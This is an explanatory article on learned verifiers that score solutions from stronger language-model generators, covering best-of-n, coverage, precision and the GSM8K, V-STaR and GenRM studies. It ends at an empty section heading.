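# Learned verifiers that score solutions from stronger generators

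## What a learned verifier does and how its errors are measured

A learned verifier is a language model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, is correct. It normally receives the problem and the solution, but not the right answer, and returns a verdict or a score. Some developers train a model for this job, and others prompt a general-purpose model to do it. They use its output to pick one solution out of many, to steer a search before any solution is complete, or to provide the reward when they train another model.

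The generator is the model that writes the candidate solutions. It is stronger than its verifier if it solves more problems by itself than the verifier would. Much of the interest in verifiers comes from this case, because if a weak model can tell a strong model's good solutions from its bad ones, developers can get better results from the strong model without first building an even stronger one.

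### One problem, six solutions

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3 but not by both. Fifty are even, 33 are multiples of 3, and 16 are multiples of 6, which both counts include. Those 16 have to come out twice, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 32 = 51. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can attempt the question repeatedly and write a different solution each time. Six attempts might look like this, with invented scores from a verifier:

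| Attempt | Calculation | Answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 + 33 − 16 | 67 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 50 + 33 − 2 × 16 | 51 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 50 + 33 − 16 | 67 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 50 + 33 | 83 | 0.07 |
| 5 | (50 − 16) + (33 − 16) | 51 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 50 + 33 − 16 | 67 | 0.52 |

Best-of-n means sampling n solutions and submitting the one the verifier scores highest. Here n is 6 and attempt 2 scores highest, so the system answers 51.

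Majority voting, also called self-consistency, submits the most frequent final answer among the samples and needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method with 40 samples per problem, and it improved arithmetic performance for all four models in the study. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that several lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Majority voting fails when most samples make the same mistake. On the six attempts above, it submits 67.

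### Coverage, and the gap between finding and choosing

Coverage, also written pass@n, is the probability that at least one of n samples is correct. If the generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 1/3, six attempts give a 91% chance of at least one correct solution. For a set of problems, one has to compute this chance for each problem and then average the results. Averaging the solve rates first gives a number that is too high, sometimes by a lot. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Its average solve rate is 27%. Using 0.27 in the formula with n = 10 gives 96%. Applying the formula to each problem's own solve rate and then averaging gives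 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and ten attempts at those add almost nothing to the average.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems from the same model. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. (They estimated coverage at smaller sample sizes by counting the correct solutions among the 10,000 and calculating the chance that a random subset of that size would include none.) They also tried three ways of choosing an answer to submit: majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model (a model that scores responses), and a majority vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, using the samples that Brown and colleagues released, found that majority voting levels off near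 43%. Even with that higher figure, the gap between having a correct solution among the samples and submitting it is roughly 55 points.

A verifier is meant to close that gap. Majority voting cannot, because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples is never the most common one. A verifier could in principle select it, although the reward model in this experiment also levelled off. The gap may also be somewhat smaller than it looks, because coverage counts any solution with the right final answer, including lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but those came from GSM8K, a set of easier, grade-school problems.

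### True positives, false positives and precision

Suppose now that the verifier simply accepts or rejects. Two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate, t, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. (Some papers report the true negative rate, which is 1 − f.) Someone who has to rely on the accepted solutions wants to know a different quantity, precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p), so

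precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule in *ROC-n-reroll* to show that this is the accuracy of a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution.

Suppose a generator solves a problem 20% of the time (p = 0.2), and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). Out of 1,000 samples, the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct solutions and 160 of the 800 wrong ones, so its precision is 180/340, or about 53%. The verification gain, meaning accuracy after filtering minus the generator's accuracy without it, is a large 33 points. Still, nearly half of the accepted solutions are wrong, even though the verifier rejects 80% of wrong solutions. Raising t to 1 would increase precision only to 56%, whereas cutting f to 0.05 would increase it to 82%. On a harder problem, with p = 0.02, the original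 verifier's precision drops to about 8%.

The same arithmetic is easier to remember in odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and t/f is 4.5, so they end at 4.5 to 4. A verifier therefore helps whenever t is larger than f, and how much it helps depends on t/f.

Plain accuracy barely separates the verifier in the example, which judges 820 of the 1,000 samples correctly, from one that rejects everything, which would judge 800 correctly. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, which is 0.85 for the verifier in the example and 0.5 for the one that rejects everything.

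Dorner and colleagues define t and f for a particular question and generator, not for the verifier alone. A different generator produces different wrong solutions, so a false positive rate measured on one model's errors may not hold for another's.

### Why a good classifier can be a bad picker

Most verifiers used for best-of-n output a score, and they accept or reject solutions only once someone sets a threshold. Best-of-n uses no threshold and selects the highest-scoring solution, so a verifier's accuracy at classifying single solutions can differ greatly from its accuracy at picking a correct one from many.

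Two extreme verifiers show how much classification accuracy and best-of-100 accuracy can differ. In both examples, p is still 0.2. Verifier A gives its highest scores to 5% of the wrong solutions, ranks all the correct ones next, and puts the remaining wrong ones at the bottom. With a threshold just below the correct solutions, it classifies 96% of samples correctly. In best-of-100, however, a single sample from that 5% makes the system submit a wrong solution, so it submits a correct one less than 2% of the time. Verifier B gives its highest score to 10% of the correct solutions and does not distinguish among the other samples. If it accepts only samples with the highest score, it classifies about 82% correctly, barely more than the 80% it would get by rejecting everything. In best-of-100, the system submits a correct solution about 89% of the time, because a hundred samples usually include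 at least one of the correct solutions that Verifier B scores highest.

Dorner and colleagues treat the general case. A verifier's ROC curve plots t against f as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. For n = 2, accuracy depends only on p and the AUROC. It equals p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC, because either both samples are correct, or one is and the verifier has to rank it first. For very large n, accuracy depends on how steeply the curve rises at its strict end, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and the rest of the curve gives little information about that slope. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers had almost the same accuracy up to n = 3 but diverged at larger n.

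When scores from many problems are pooled, a verifier also looks better as a classifier if it gives high scores to solutions of easy problems, most of which are right. Those high scores do not help anyone choose between two solutions to the same problem. Iyengar finds that a verifier of software patches has an AUROC of 0.79 when all problems are pooled and 0.75 within problems.

A verifier's scores can also be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the solutions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing which solution best-of-n selects. Calibration matters in systems that act on the score itself. For example, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, stop generating as soon as one candidate's score passes a threshold.

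### Kinds of verifier

A discriminative verifier outputs a score directly, without writing any reasoning. A generative verifier gives its verdict as text, usually after written reasoning, so it can redo a calculation on the way. The price is time. Kim and colleagues built a very small discriminative verifier that takes 0.006 seconds over 16 candidates, against about 130 seconds for a method that prompts a language model to choose among them. (Theirs is also unusual in reading all the candidates together. Most discriminative verifiers score each one alone.)

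An outcome verifier learns from labels based only on whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out counts as a good example. A process verifier scores each step. Developers also use process verifiers to guide a search over unfinished solutions. They use value models for the same purpose. A value model estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end correctly.

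A reference-based verifier sees the known answer and decides whether the candidate's answer matches it. This is far easier than judging a solution without the answer, because the verifier mostly has to recognize equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Even so, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that verifiers for math benchmarks often recognize only some of the valid responses. Reference-based verifiers are useful for grading and training, where the answer is already known, but not for new questions.

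Other verifiers involve no learning. A proof checker such as Lean mechanically checks a mathematical proof, provided the proof is written in its formal language. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They can miss a bug that appears only on other inputs, and they also fail some correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the tests from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed. Tests therefore also have a t and an f, and the same precision formula applies to them.

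### Whether checking is easier than solving

Learned verifiers rest on the hope that checking a solution takes less ability than finding one. Sudoku is the usual example, since a puzzle is hard to fill in but trivial to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search. Anyone with a reliable check can solve a problem by testing candidates one by one, so the two tasks differ in the time it takes to go through the candidates. Whether a clever method can always avoid that long search is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science.

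It is less clear how far this carries over to a model reading a math solution. A checker can verify a Sudoku from the completed grid alone, but to reject the bare answer 67, a verifier must either do the count itself or find the faulty step in the written solution. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* argues that the asymmetry is important, but acknowledges that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to documented cases in which language models' ability to generate appears to outpace their ability to verify.

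A verifier that cannot solve a problem may not recognize a plausible wrong answer to it. A verifier that would itself subtract the overlap only once is likely to accept all three solutions that end in 67, and it may well reject the two correct ones. Zhou and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models that solve problems better also judge solutions better. But the verifier can read the generator's written reasoning, and spotting one bad step can take less skill than working out the whole solution.

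*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support for that. Three models checked their own solutions to hard math problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This is weak evidence, because a verifier that approved every step would be right about every correct step and wrong about every incorrect one, making the two shares equal. The result shows only that the models judged steps better than such a verifier would.

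A verifier can be useful on a problem it cannot solve, as long as it accepts correct solutions at a higher rate (t) than incorrect ones (f). A strong generator's mistakes may look much like its correct work. If the verifier accepts both equally often, t/f is 1, and filtering with it does not change the generator's accuracy.

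## OpenAI's verifiers for grade-school math, 2021

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI described what became the standard method for training an outcome verifier. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Even its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, often failed at word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve.

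OpenAI hired people to write the 8,500 grade-school math problems in GSM8K, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3. The dogs' weekly total is 7 × (15 + 6) = 147 kilograms. A 6-billion-parameter (6B) version of GPT-3, trained on GSM8K, computed 5 × 7 + 2 × 7 and answered 49. The arithmetic is right, but the model left out the number of shepherds and the amount each bulldog eats.

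Later systems score much higher than OpenAI's did in 2021. OpenAI's announcement reported that its system solved 55% of a sample of GSM8K problems, on which a small group of 9-to-12-year-olds scored 60%. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, reports 82% on the test set for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using one attempt per problem and no verifier. *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists accuracies of about 89% to 95% for best-of-n with verifiers of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Scores can't rise much further because some of the problems are faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) puts the faulty share at 5%. *KisMATH* (2025) gives about 2% of 1,000 test problems, but counts only errors found when the answer from OpenAI's o3 model differed from the official one.

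### The recipe

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a generator, training an existing model further on the training problems and their human-written solutions for two epochs, or passes through the data. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one, even if its reasoning was flawed. They trained the verifier on these labeled solutions for one epoch. At test time, the system used best-of-100 on each new problem.

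The generator was trained for only two epochs. More training would have kept raising its accuracy on a single attempt, but its coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. A model trained repeatedly on the same solutions becomes overconfident, so its samples start to look alike. A generator that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has 50% coverage however often it samples. A second generator that solves every problem 30% of the time is worse on a single attempt, but its coverage at 100 samples is almost 100%. A verifier can help the second generator much more, and it can train on both right and wrong solutions to every training problem.

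The generator also had to write out its steps. When the team trained a 6B model to give only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. All the models could call a calculator, because GPT-3 often got plain arithmetic wrong. More of the remaining mistakes therefore came from setting up the wrong calculation, as in the one about the dogs.

The verifier is a language model with one spare output that serves as the score. It normally starts as a copy of the generator. It is then trained both to predict whether a solution is correct and to predict the next word of the human-written solutions, as the generator was. Verifiers trained with this added language-modeling loss did better than those trained only to predict correctness. The team's explanation is that learning more about how solutions are written should help the verifier distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

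### A large gain, but only with enough problems

On the full training set, a 6B generator with a 6B verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size.

That figure counts parameters, not the computation spent on each question. Computation per word is roughly proportional to parameters, so writing 100 solutions with a 6B model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as writing one of the same length with a 175B model (600 against 175). Scoring the 100 solutions takes about as much computation as writing them. The small system took far less computation to train but probably several times more to run.

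Extending the trend in model size, the team estimated that fine-tuning alone would require a model with 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. They called the extrapolation naive, and Korman's 0.6B model shows how inaccurate such a trend can become once training methods and the underlying models improve.

On small training sets, the verifier gave no benefit. The likely reason is that a verifier can get its training labels right without learning anything about reasoning. With 500 training problems, it sees 50,000 solutions but only 500 correct final answers. It can memorize the answer to each problem and reject solutions that reach any other, which doesn't help on new problems. Cobbe and colleagues believe that, with little data, the verifier memorizes answers faster than it learns to recognize good reasoning. If so, it needs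 more training problems, and sampling more solutions to the same ones would not help much.

Verifiers improved faster than the fine-tuning baseline as the number of training problems grew. The 175B verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6B verifiers to overtake fine-tuning at their own size. The 175B verifier results come from one training run per data size, compared with three for the other models, so the exact crossover is uncertain.

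### Scoring after every token

By default, Cobbe and colleagues had the verifier give a score after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the solution instead of only at the end. The target at every token was 1 if the finished solution was correct and 0 if it was not.

Suppose that a fraction q of the solutions with a given opening turn out to be correct. The training penalty is the squared difference between score and target, so a score of s after that opening costs on average

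q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²,

which is smallest at s = q. The verifier therefore learns to estimate q, which makes it a value model too.

Judging a solution at every token is harder and noisier than judging it once it is finished. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up ahead, and it was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had already begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that memorization is again the cause of the overfitting. Halfway through a solution there is no final answer to compare with a memorized one, so the token-level verifier has to learn from the reasoning.

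An experiment with dropout also supports the view that overfitting was the main difference between the two designs. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, randomly switches off part of a network during training. With 20% dropout, the verifiers that scored only finished solutions reached about the same accuracy as the token-level ones, which gained only slightly from dropout.

Token-level scores also show where a verifier changes its estimate. In one hand-picked example, the score is high until the solution gives a total of $64 instead of adding 64, 16 and 8, and then the score falls. In another, the solution subtracts $400 from the price of the wrong piece of jewelry, and the verifier still gives it a high score.

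### A small verifier with a large generator

The generator and the verifier were usually the same size. In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues varied the two sizes separately, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification still worked very well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. This suggested to them that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

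A large generator starts from a higher solve rate, so the comparison doesn't show that small models judge almost as well as large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large generator solves 40% of problems and the small one 20%, and that the ratio of true to false positive rates (t/f) is 3 for the small verifier and 6 for the large one. By the odds formula from the previous section, the large generator with the small verifier has odds of 2 to 1, or 67% correct. The small generator with the large verifier has odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The first pair does better even though its verifier's ratio is half as large. With the large verifier, the large generator would reach 80%.

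So the result is mainly guidance on whether to put more parameters in the generator or the verifier. The finding that the small verifier helped the large generator at all is more relevant to whether weak models can judge stronger ones. But the verifier was trained with labels from an answer key, on solutions from the generator it would later judge, and was tested on the same kind of problems. The results therefore don't show that a weak model could judge a strong one on problems whose answers nobody knows.

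Korman also tested a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target, with 32 attempts per puzzle. Among puzzles with both right and wrong attempts, picking the attempt with the shortest reasoning gave a correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 75% for majority voting and 56% for a random pick. The rule works without checking the solution because this model tends to write longer reasoning when it is stuck. On GSM8K the same rule reached only 70%, below majority voting at 75%.

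Heuristics fitted to one generator sometimes work on another. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes an 8B verifier that was trained on solutions from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and also works on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school math competition, the verifier and Qwen3-32B together reached 77% accuracy using three-quarters as many tokens as majority voting. However, this verifier generates written explanations for its judgments, so it may depend less on surface features than the 2021 verifiers did.

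A closer modern relative comes from Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Their discriminative verifier has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on solutions from ten models, including the 32B generator that they later tested it on. These are the results on AIME 2025 with 32 samples per problem:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
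| One sample, no selection | 51.9% |
| Best-of-32 with the 1.5B verifier | 60.8% |
| Majority voting | 66.6% |
| Majority voting weighted by verifier scores | 68.8% |

A verifier one-twentieth the size of the generator added nine points to its accuracy, which fits the 2021 finding. But majority voting alone added almost fifteen, so the verifier's contribution in practice is the two points it adds to voting. Scoring 32 solutions took only 1.7 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes to write them.

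Labels based on final answers may partly explain why such verifiers stay shallow. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, argue that these labels can teach a verifier whether a solution is wrong but not where the flaw is. They trained verifiers to imitate the feedback that the same model writes when it can see a reference solution. An 8B generator then used the verifiers' feedback to revise its work on problems that it normally solves less than a fifth of the time. It reached 26.4% with a trained 4B verifier, almost as much as with a trained 8B verifier (27.4%). With a trained 1.7B verifier it reached 21.7%, about the same as with an untrained 8B verifier. Here too, small verifiers became useful to a larger generator only after training that drew on known solutions; before training, the two smaller verifiers had done no better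 than the 8B model checking itself.

### Four hundred samples, and then a decline

With the 6B models, accuracy rose as the generator wrote more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 solutions per problem in most experiments because that gave most of the gain.

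OpenAI's researchers improved accuracy further by letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Letting only the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 samples, while about 30 worked best with 3,200. Best-of-n picks a wrong solution if it has the highest score, but in a vote that solution loses unless other high-scoring solutions share its answer. Montgomery and colleagues saw the same contrast on AIME problems, where best-of-n levelled off and even fell as samples were added, while weighted voting kept improving slowly.

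### V-STaR: collecting solutions over several rounds

The 2021 verifiers were trained on one batch of solutions from one fixed generator. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) collected solutions in rounds. It built on an older method, STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions and discards the wrong ones. V-STaR kept the wrong solutions as well, because a verifier needs them for training.

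In each round, the generator writes 16 solutions to every training problem. The correct ones join the generator's training set, and all of them join the verifier's. The next round starts with a new generator trained on the larger set. After three rounds, the verifier trains on all the solutions collected for it. Because the generator improves from round to round, its wrong solutions should become more convincing, which gives the verifier harder examples.

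The verifier also trains differently, learning from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem instead of predicting a label for each solution. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability that the verifier assigns to the correct solution relative to the incorrect one, measured against a fixed reference model. That probability later serves as the score. The pairs match the task in best-of-n, where a verifier only has to compare solutions to the same problem.

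Hosseini and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They report gains of 6 to 17 points on math and 4 to 12 points on code over both STaR-style training and a verifier trained on a single batch. In a more telling comparison, the three-round version did better on all four test sets than a version that collected the same 48 solutions per problem in one round. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the verifiers improved more from round to round than the generators did, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points.

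They also trained a verifier in the 2021 style on the same data, and on GSM8K it stopped making good use of candidates beyond four. I would not conclude much about the original recipe from this, because to save computation they trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model fixed. The 2021 verifiers kept improving up to 400 samples.

One contribution is useful to anybody measuring a verifier. Running best-of-k repeatedly on random batches gives noisy estimates, so Hosseini and colleagues calculate the average directly. Take N scored solutions and rank them from the highest score to the lowest. The solution at rank r wins a random batch of k if it is in the batch and the other k − 1 all come from the N − r solutions below it. The chance of that is

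C(N − r, k − 1) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these chances for the correct solutions gives the best-of-k accuracy. In the six-attempt example from the previous section, the two correct attempts rank first and second, so best-of-2 accuracy is (5 + 4)/15, or 60%.

On GSM8K and MBPP, accuracy changed little beyond 16 candidates. On GSM8K, the verifier's lead over majority voting was large up to 64 candidates and then narrowed slightly.

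### An outcome verifier for geometry, 2026

The recipe is still in use. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, trained a 7B verifier for one epoch on 31,701 solutions to geometry problems, labeled by final answer. The verifier reads a problem and a solution, and scores the solution by the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". They tested it on 441 problems, 406 of which a specialized geometry program had failed to solve. The generator, also a 7B model, solved 24.2% of them on an average attempt.

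With 16 samples per problem, coverage was 68.9%. Majority voting reached 33.6%, best-of-16 reached 36.5%, and voting weighted by the verifier's scores reached 38.0%. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage by almost nine points and the accuracy of weighted voting by 0.1 points.

The verifier classified solutions fairly well overall, with an AUROC of 0.82 across all solutions pooled together, but it did much worse when correct solutions were rare. When exactly one of the 16 solutions had the right answer, picking the verifier's top-ranked solution (best-of-16) found it 15% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. Weighted voting was only 5% accurate on these problems because a lone correct solution gets no votes from other solutions. When three or more solutions had the right answer, weighted voting reached 76% accuracy and best-of-16 reached 68%.

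Yue and Qu also changed the sizes of both models. A 14B generator raised coverage by 2.8 points but accuracy after weighted voting by only 0.6, which could easily be noise. A 32B verifier, tested on a different set of 184 problems, raised accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%. This reverses the 2021 pattern, in which the generator's size mattered more. The two changes are hard to compare, since the test sets differ and the larger verifier also belongs to a newer family of models. But the verifier may have been the bottleneck, failing to select most of the correct answers that the 14B generator added, which would explain the small gain in accuracy.

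## Google DeepMind's generative verifiers, 2024

Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifiers were discriminative. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained verifiers to write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. They did the work largely at Google DeepMind and called the method GenRM, for generative reward model.

### The probability of "Yes"

In its simplest version, GenRM writes no reasoning. The verifier receives a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and it learns to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and GenRM uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. A solution that gets "Yes" with probability 0.95 therefore ranks above one that gets it with probability 0.6. (Yue and Qu's geometry verifier scores solutions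 in the same way.)

The 2021 verifiers needed a special output for the score. GenRM's verdict is ordinary text, so the verifier can learn it with the same loss that trains a model to write anything else. That makes it easy to train one model on two tasks at once:

total loss = loss on verifying + λ × loss on solving.

The solving loss trains the model to imitate correct solutions, and λ, the weight on this loss, was 1/4 for grade-school math. Training on solving made the verifiers more accurate on every task the team tried, although too large a λ made them worse. Learning to write checks of solutions also gave the models higher coverage when they solved problems themselves.

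The full version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), writes a rationale first. It goes through the solution step by step, and only then answers the yes/no question. The score is still the probability of "Yes", but it now depends on the rationale that the verifier has just written. Any single rationale can contain a mistake, so the verifier writes K of them and the system averages the results:

score = (1/K) × [P(Yes | rationale 1) + … + P(Yes | rationale K)].

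Zhang and colleagues used K = 32 rationales for their main results. If 24 rationales lead to a near-certain "No" and 8 to a near-certain "Yes", the score is about 0.25. Averaging evens out random errors, but not a mistake that the verifier makes in every rationale. With Weaver, an ensemble of weak verifiers covered later, extra votes can even lower precision.

Most of GenRM's advantage came from the written reasoning. Without it, GenRM did about as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better. With or without the reasoning, GenRM beat verifiers trained with DPO, the method V-STaR used.

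### Where the training rationales came from

An answer key is enough to train a verifier that outputs only "Yes" or "No", but training one that generates rationales requires example rationales, and paying people to write thousands of them is expensive. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, to generate them. The solutions also came from Gemini, which generated 50 for each of about 7,200 GSM8K training problems. The team used at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions per problem.

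Asking Gemini to check each solution and keeping the rationales whose verdict matches the answer key can let through many lucky guesses, because a guessed yes/no verdict is right half the time. Suppose Gemini finds the flaw in 30% of cases and guesses in the other 70%. The filter keeps the 30% and half of the guesses, so 35 of every 65 rationales kept are guesses.

The team therefore gave Gemini a second solution to the same problem, one that had reached the right answer, under the label "Expected Answer", and told it to use this to find any wrong step. They then dropped rationales whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. They also dropped all of a solution's rationales unless more than half agreed with the key. This second filter catches some mislabeled solutions, such as a correct one that the answer-checking program failed to recognize. The verifier was never given the second solution,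 in training or afterwards, because no known correct solution is available when the verifier is in use.

Verifiers trained on these rationales did much better than verifiers trained on rationales that Gemini wrote unaided. For two simple text tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of several words, the team used a program to generate flawless rationales. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, served as both generator and verifier. The team trained it on lists of two to four words and tested it on lists of five or six. Average accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved with the same solutions. The math verifiers learned from rationales that contained errors, so their results may understate what the method can do with better data.

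### The streaming subscriptions

In one GSM8K test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but bundling them saves him 20%. The task is to calculate how much he saves by cancelling cable.

The bundle costs 80% of $20, or $16, so Tim pays $26 in total and saves $34. The error in the solution under review is ignoring the word "each". It uses 80% of $10 instead, which gives $8 for the bundle, $18 in total, and an answer of $42, though the arithmetic is correct on every line.

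A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT scored it 0.0015. GenRM-CoT's rationale marked the cable and Netflix prices as correct but the $8 bundle price as wrong. It calculated that two $10 services cost $16 after a 20% discount, and used that figure to reach $34.

In the rationale, the line with the $16 begins with "Expected Answer", although the verifier was not given an expected answer. The phrase is left over from the training rationales, where it introduced a correct solution that Gemini could see. Here it introduces a solution that the verifier works out itself. To a large extent, then, GenRM-CoT checks a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the two solutions.

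Another published example shows the same pattern more clearly. In the problem, John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago, so John was 8, Jim was 4, and Jim is now 24. The solution sets up the false equation 2x − 20 = 28 and arrives at 44. GenRM-CoT correctly rejects the solution but misidentifies the error. Its rationale marks the equation as correct, objects only to the last step, and then solves the problem properly and gets 24. Training would not have discouraged this, since the filter checked only verdicts. The misdiagnosis matters little for best-of-n, which uses only the score, but it would mislead a person who relied on the rationale to repair the solution.

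Zhang and colleagues picked these examples, so they illustrate how the verifier works but not how often it succeeds. Some rejections are also marginal. GenRM-CoT gave a score of 0.44 to a competition problem solution with an algebra mistake, while the discriminative verifier gave it 0.83.

### Gemma judging Gemini

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems with a single attempt at each. Accuracy rose to 93.4% when a verifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, picked one of 16 Gemini solutions to each problem. The team noted that this was higher than the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

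Zhang and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge its own solutions, again with written reasoning and 32 votes. Trained Gemma verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters all did better. The team describes Gemini as the more capable model, but it may be only barely more capable than the 9B verifier, which belongs to a later generation. The 2B verifier is therefore the clearer example of a weak model judging a stronger one.

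The comparison favored the Gemma verifiers, however. They had trained on many thousands of Gemini's solutions, labeled using an answer key, and on rationales that Gemini wrote after seeing a correct solution. The prompted Gemini had none of this. The weak verifier had therefore learned from the strong model's own judgments, which the answer key had improved. GenRM used no model stronger than Gemini, unlike earlier methods that relied on people or a better model for the critiques. But it needs problems with known answers, as the 2021 method did.

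### From grade-school problems to harder ones

If a verifier trained on easy problems also works on hard ones, developers could collect labels where answers are known and use the verifier where they are not. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 competition problems from MATH, without training the verifier on any MATH problems. Gemini solved 28% on a single attempt and 44.6% when the 9B verifier picked the best of 32 solutions, beating majority voting. GenRM-CoT matched a discriminative verifier choosing among 32 solutions while using 6.4 times fewer, about 5.

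The score of 44.6% is as dated as the one on GSM8K. The pattern across difficulty levels is more informative, and the team's results on the math subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, show it well. The verifiers here had again trained only on grade-school problems, and the last two columns give best-of-n accuracy:

| Subject | One attempt | Discriminative verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
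| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a trained verifier of either kind. Written reasoning adds half a point in the easiest subject and 3.5 points in the hardest. One would expect this if a discriminative verifier relies partly on features of grade-school solutions that are less informative on other problems, while a verifier that redoes the calculation can use its general mathematical knowledge. Gemini generated all the solutions, so these tests show transfer to new problems but not to a new generator.

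### More parameters, more rationales, more votes

GenRM verifiers built on larger Gemma models did better on MATH, and they outperformed discriminative verifiers at all three sizes. The 9B model also came from a newer family, so size was not the only difference. GenRM also improved when trained on more solutions per problem, from 8 up to 32, and on several rationales per solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on several rationales keeps the verifier from overfitting to the errors in any one of them.

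More votes at test time also helped. On GSM8K, averaging two sampled rationales beat using a single rationale generated without randomness, and accuracy kept rising with further votes. On MMLU's college mathematics, even one rationale per solution could beat the discriminative verifier. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require 32 votes, which matters because votes take a lot of compute.

### What the critiques cost

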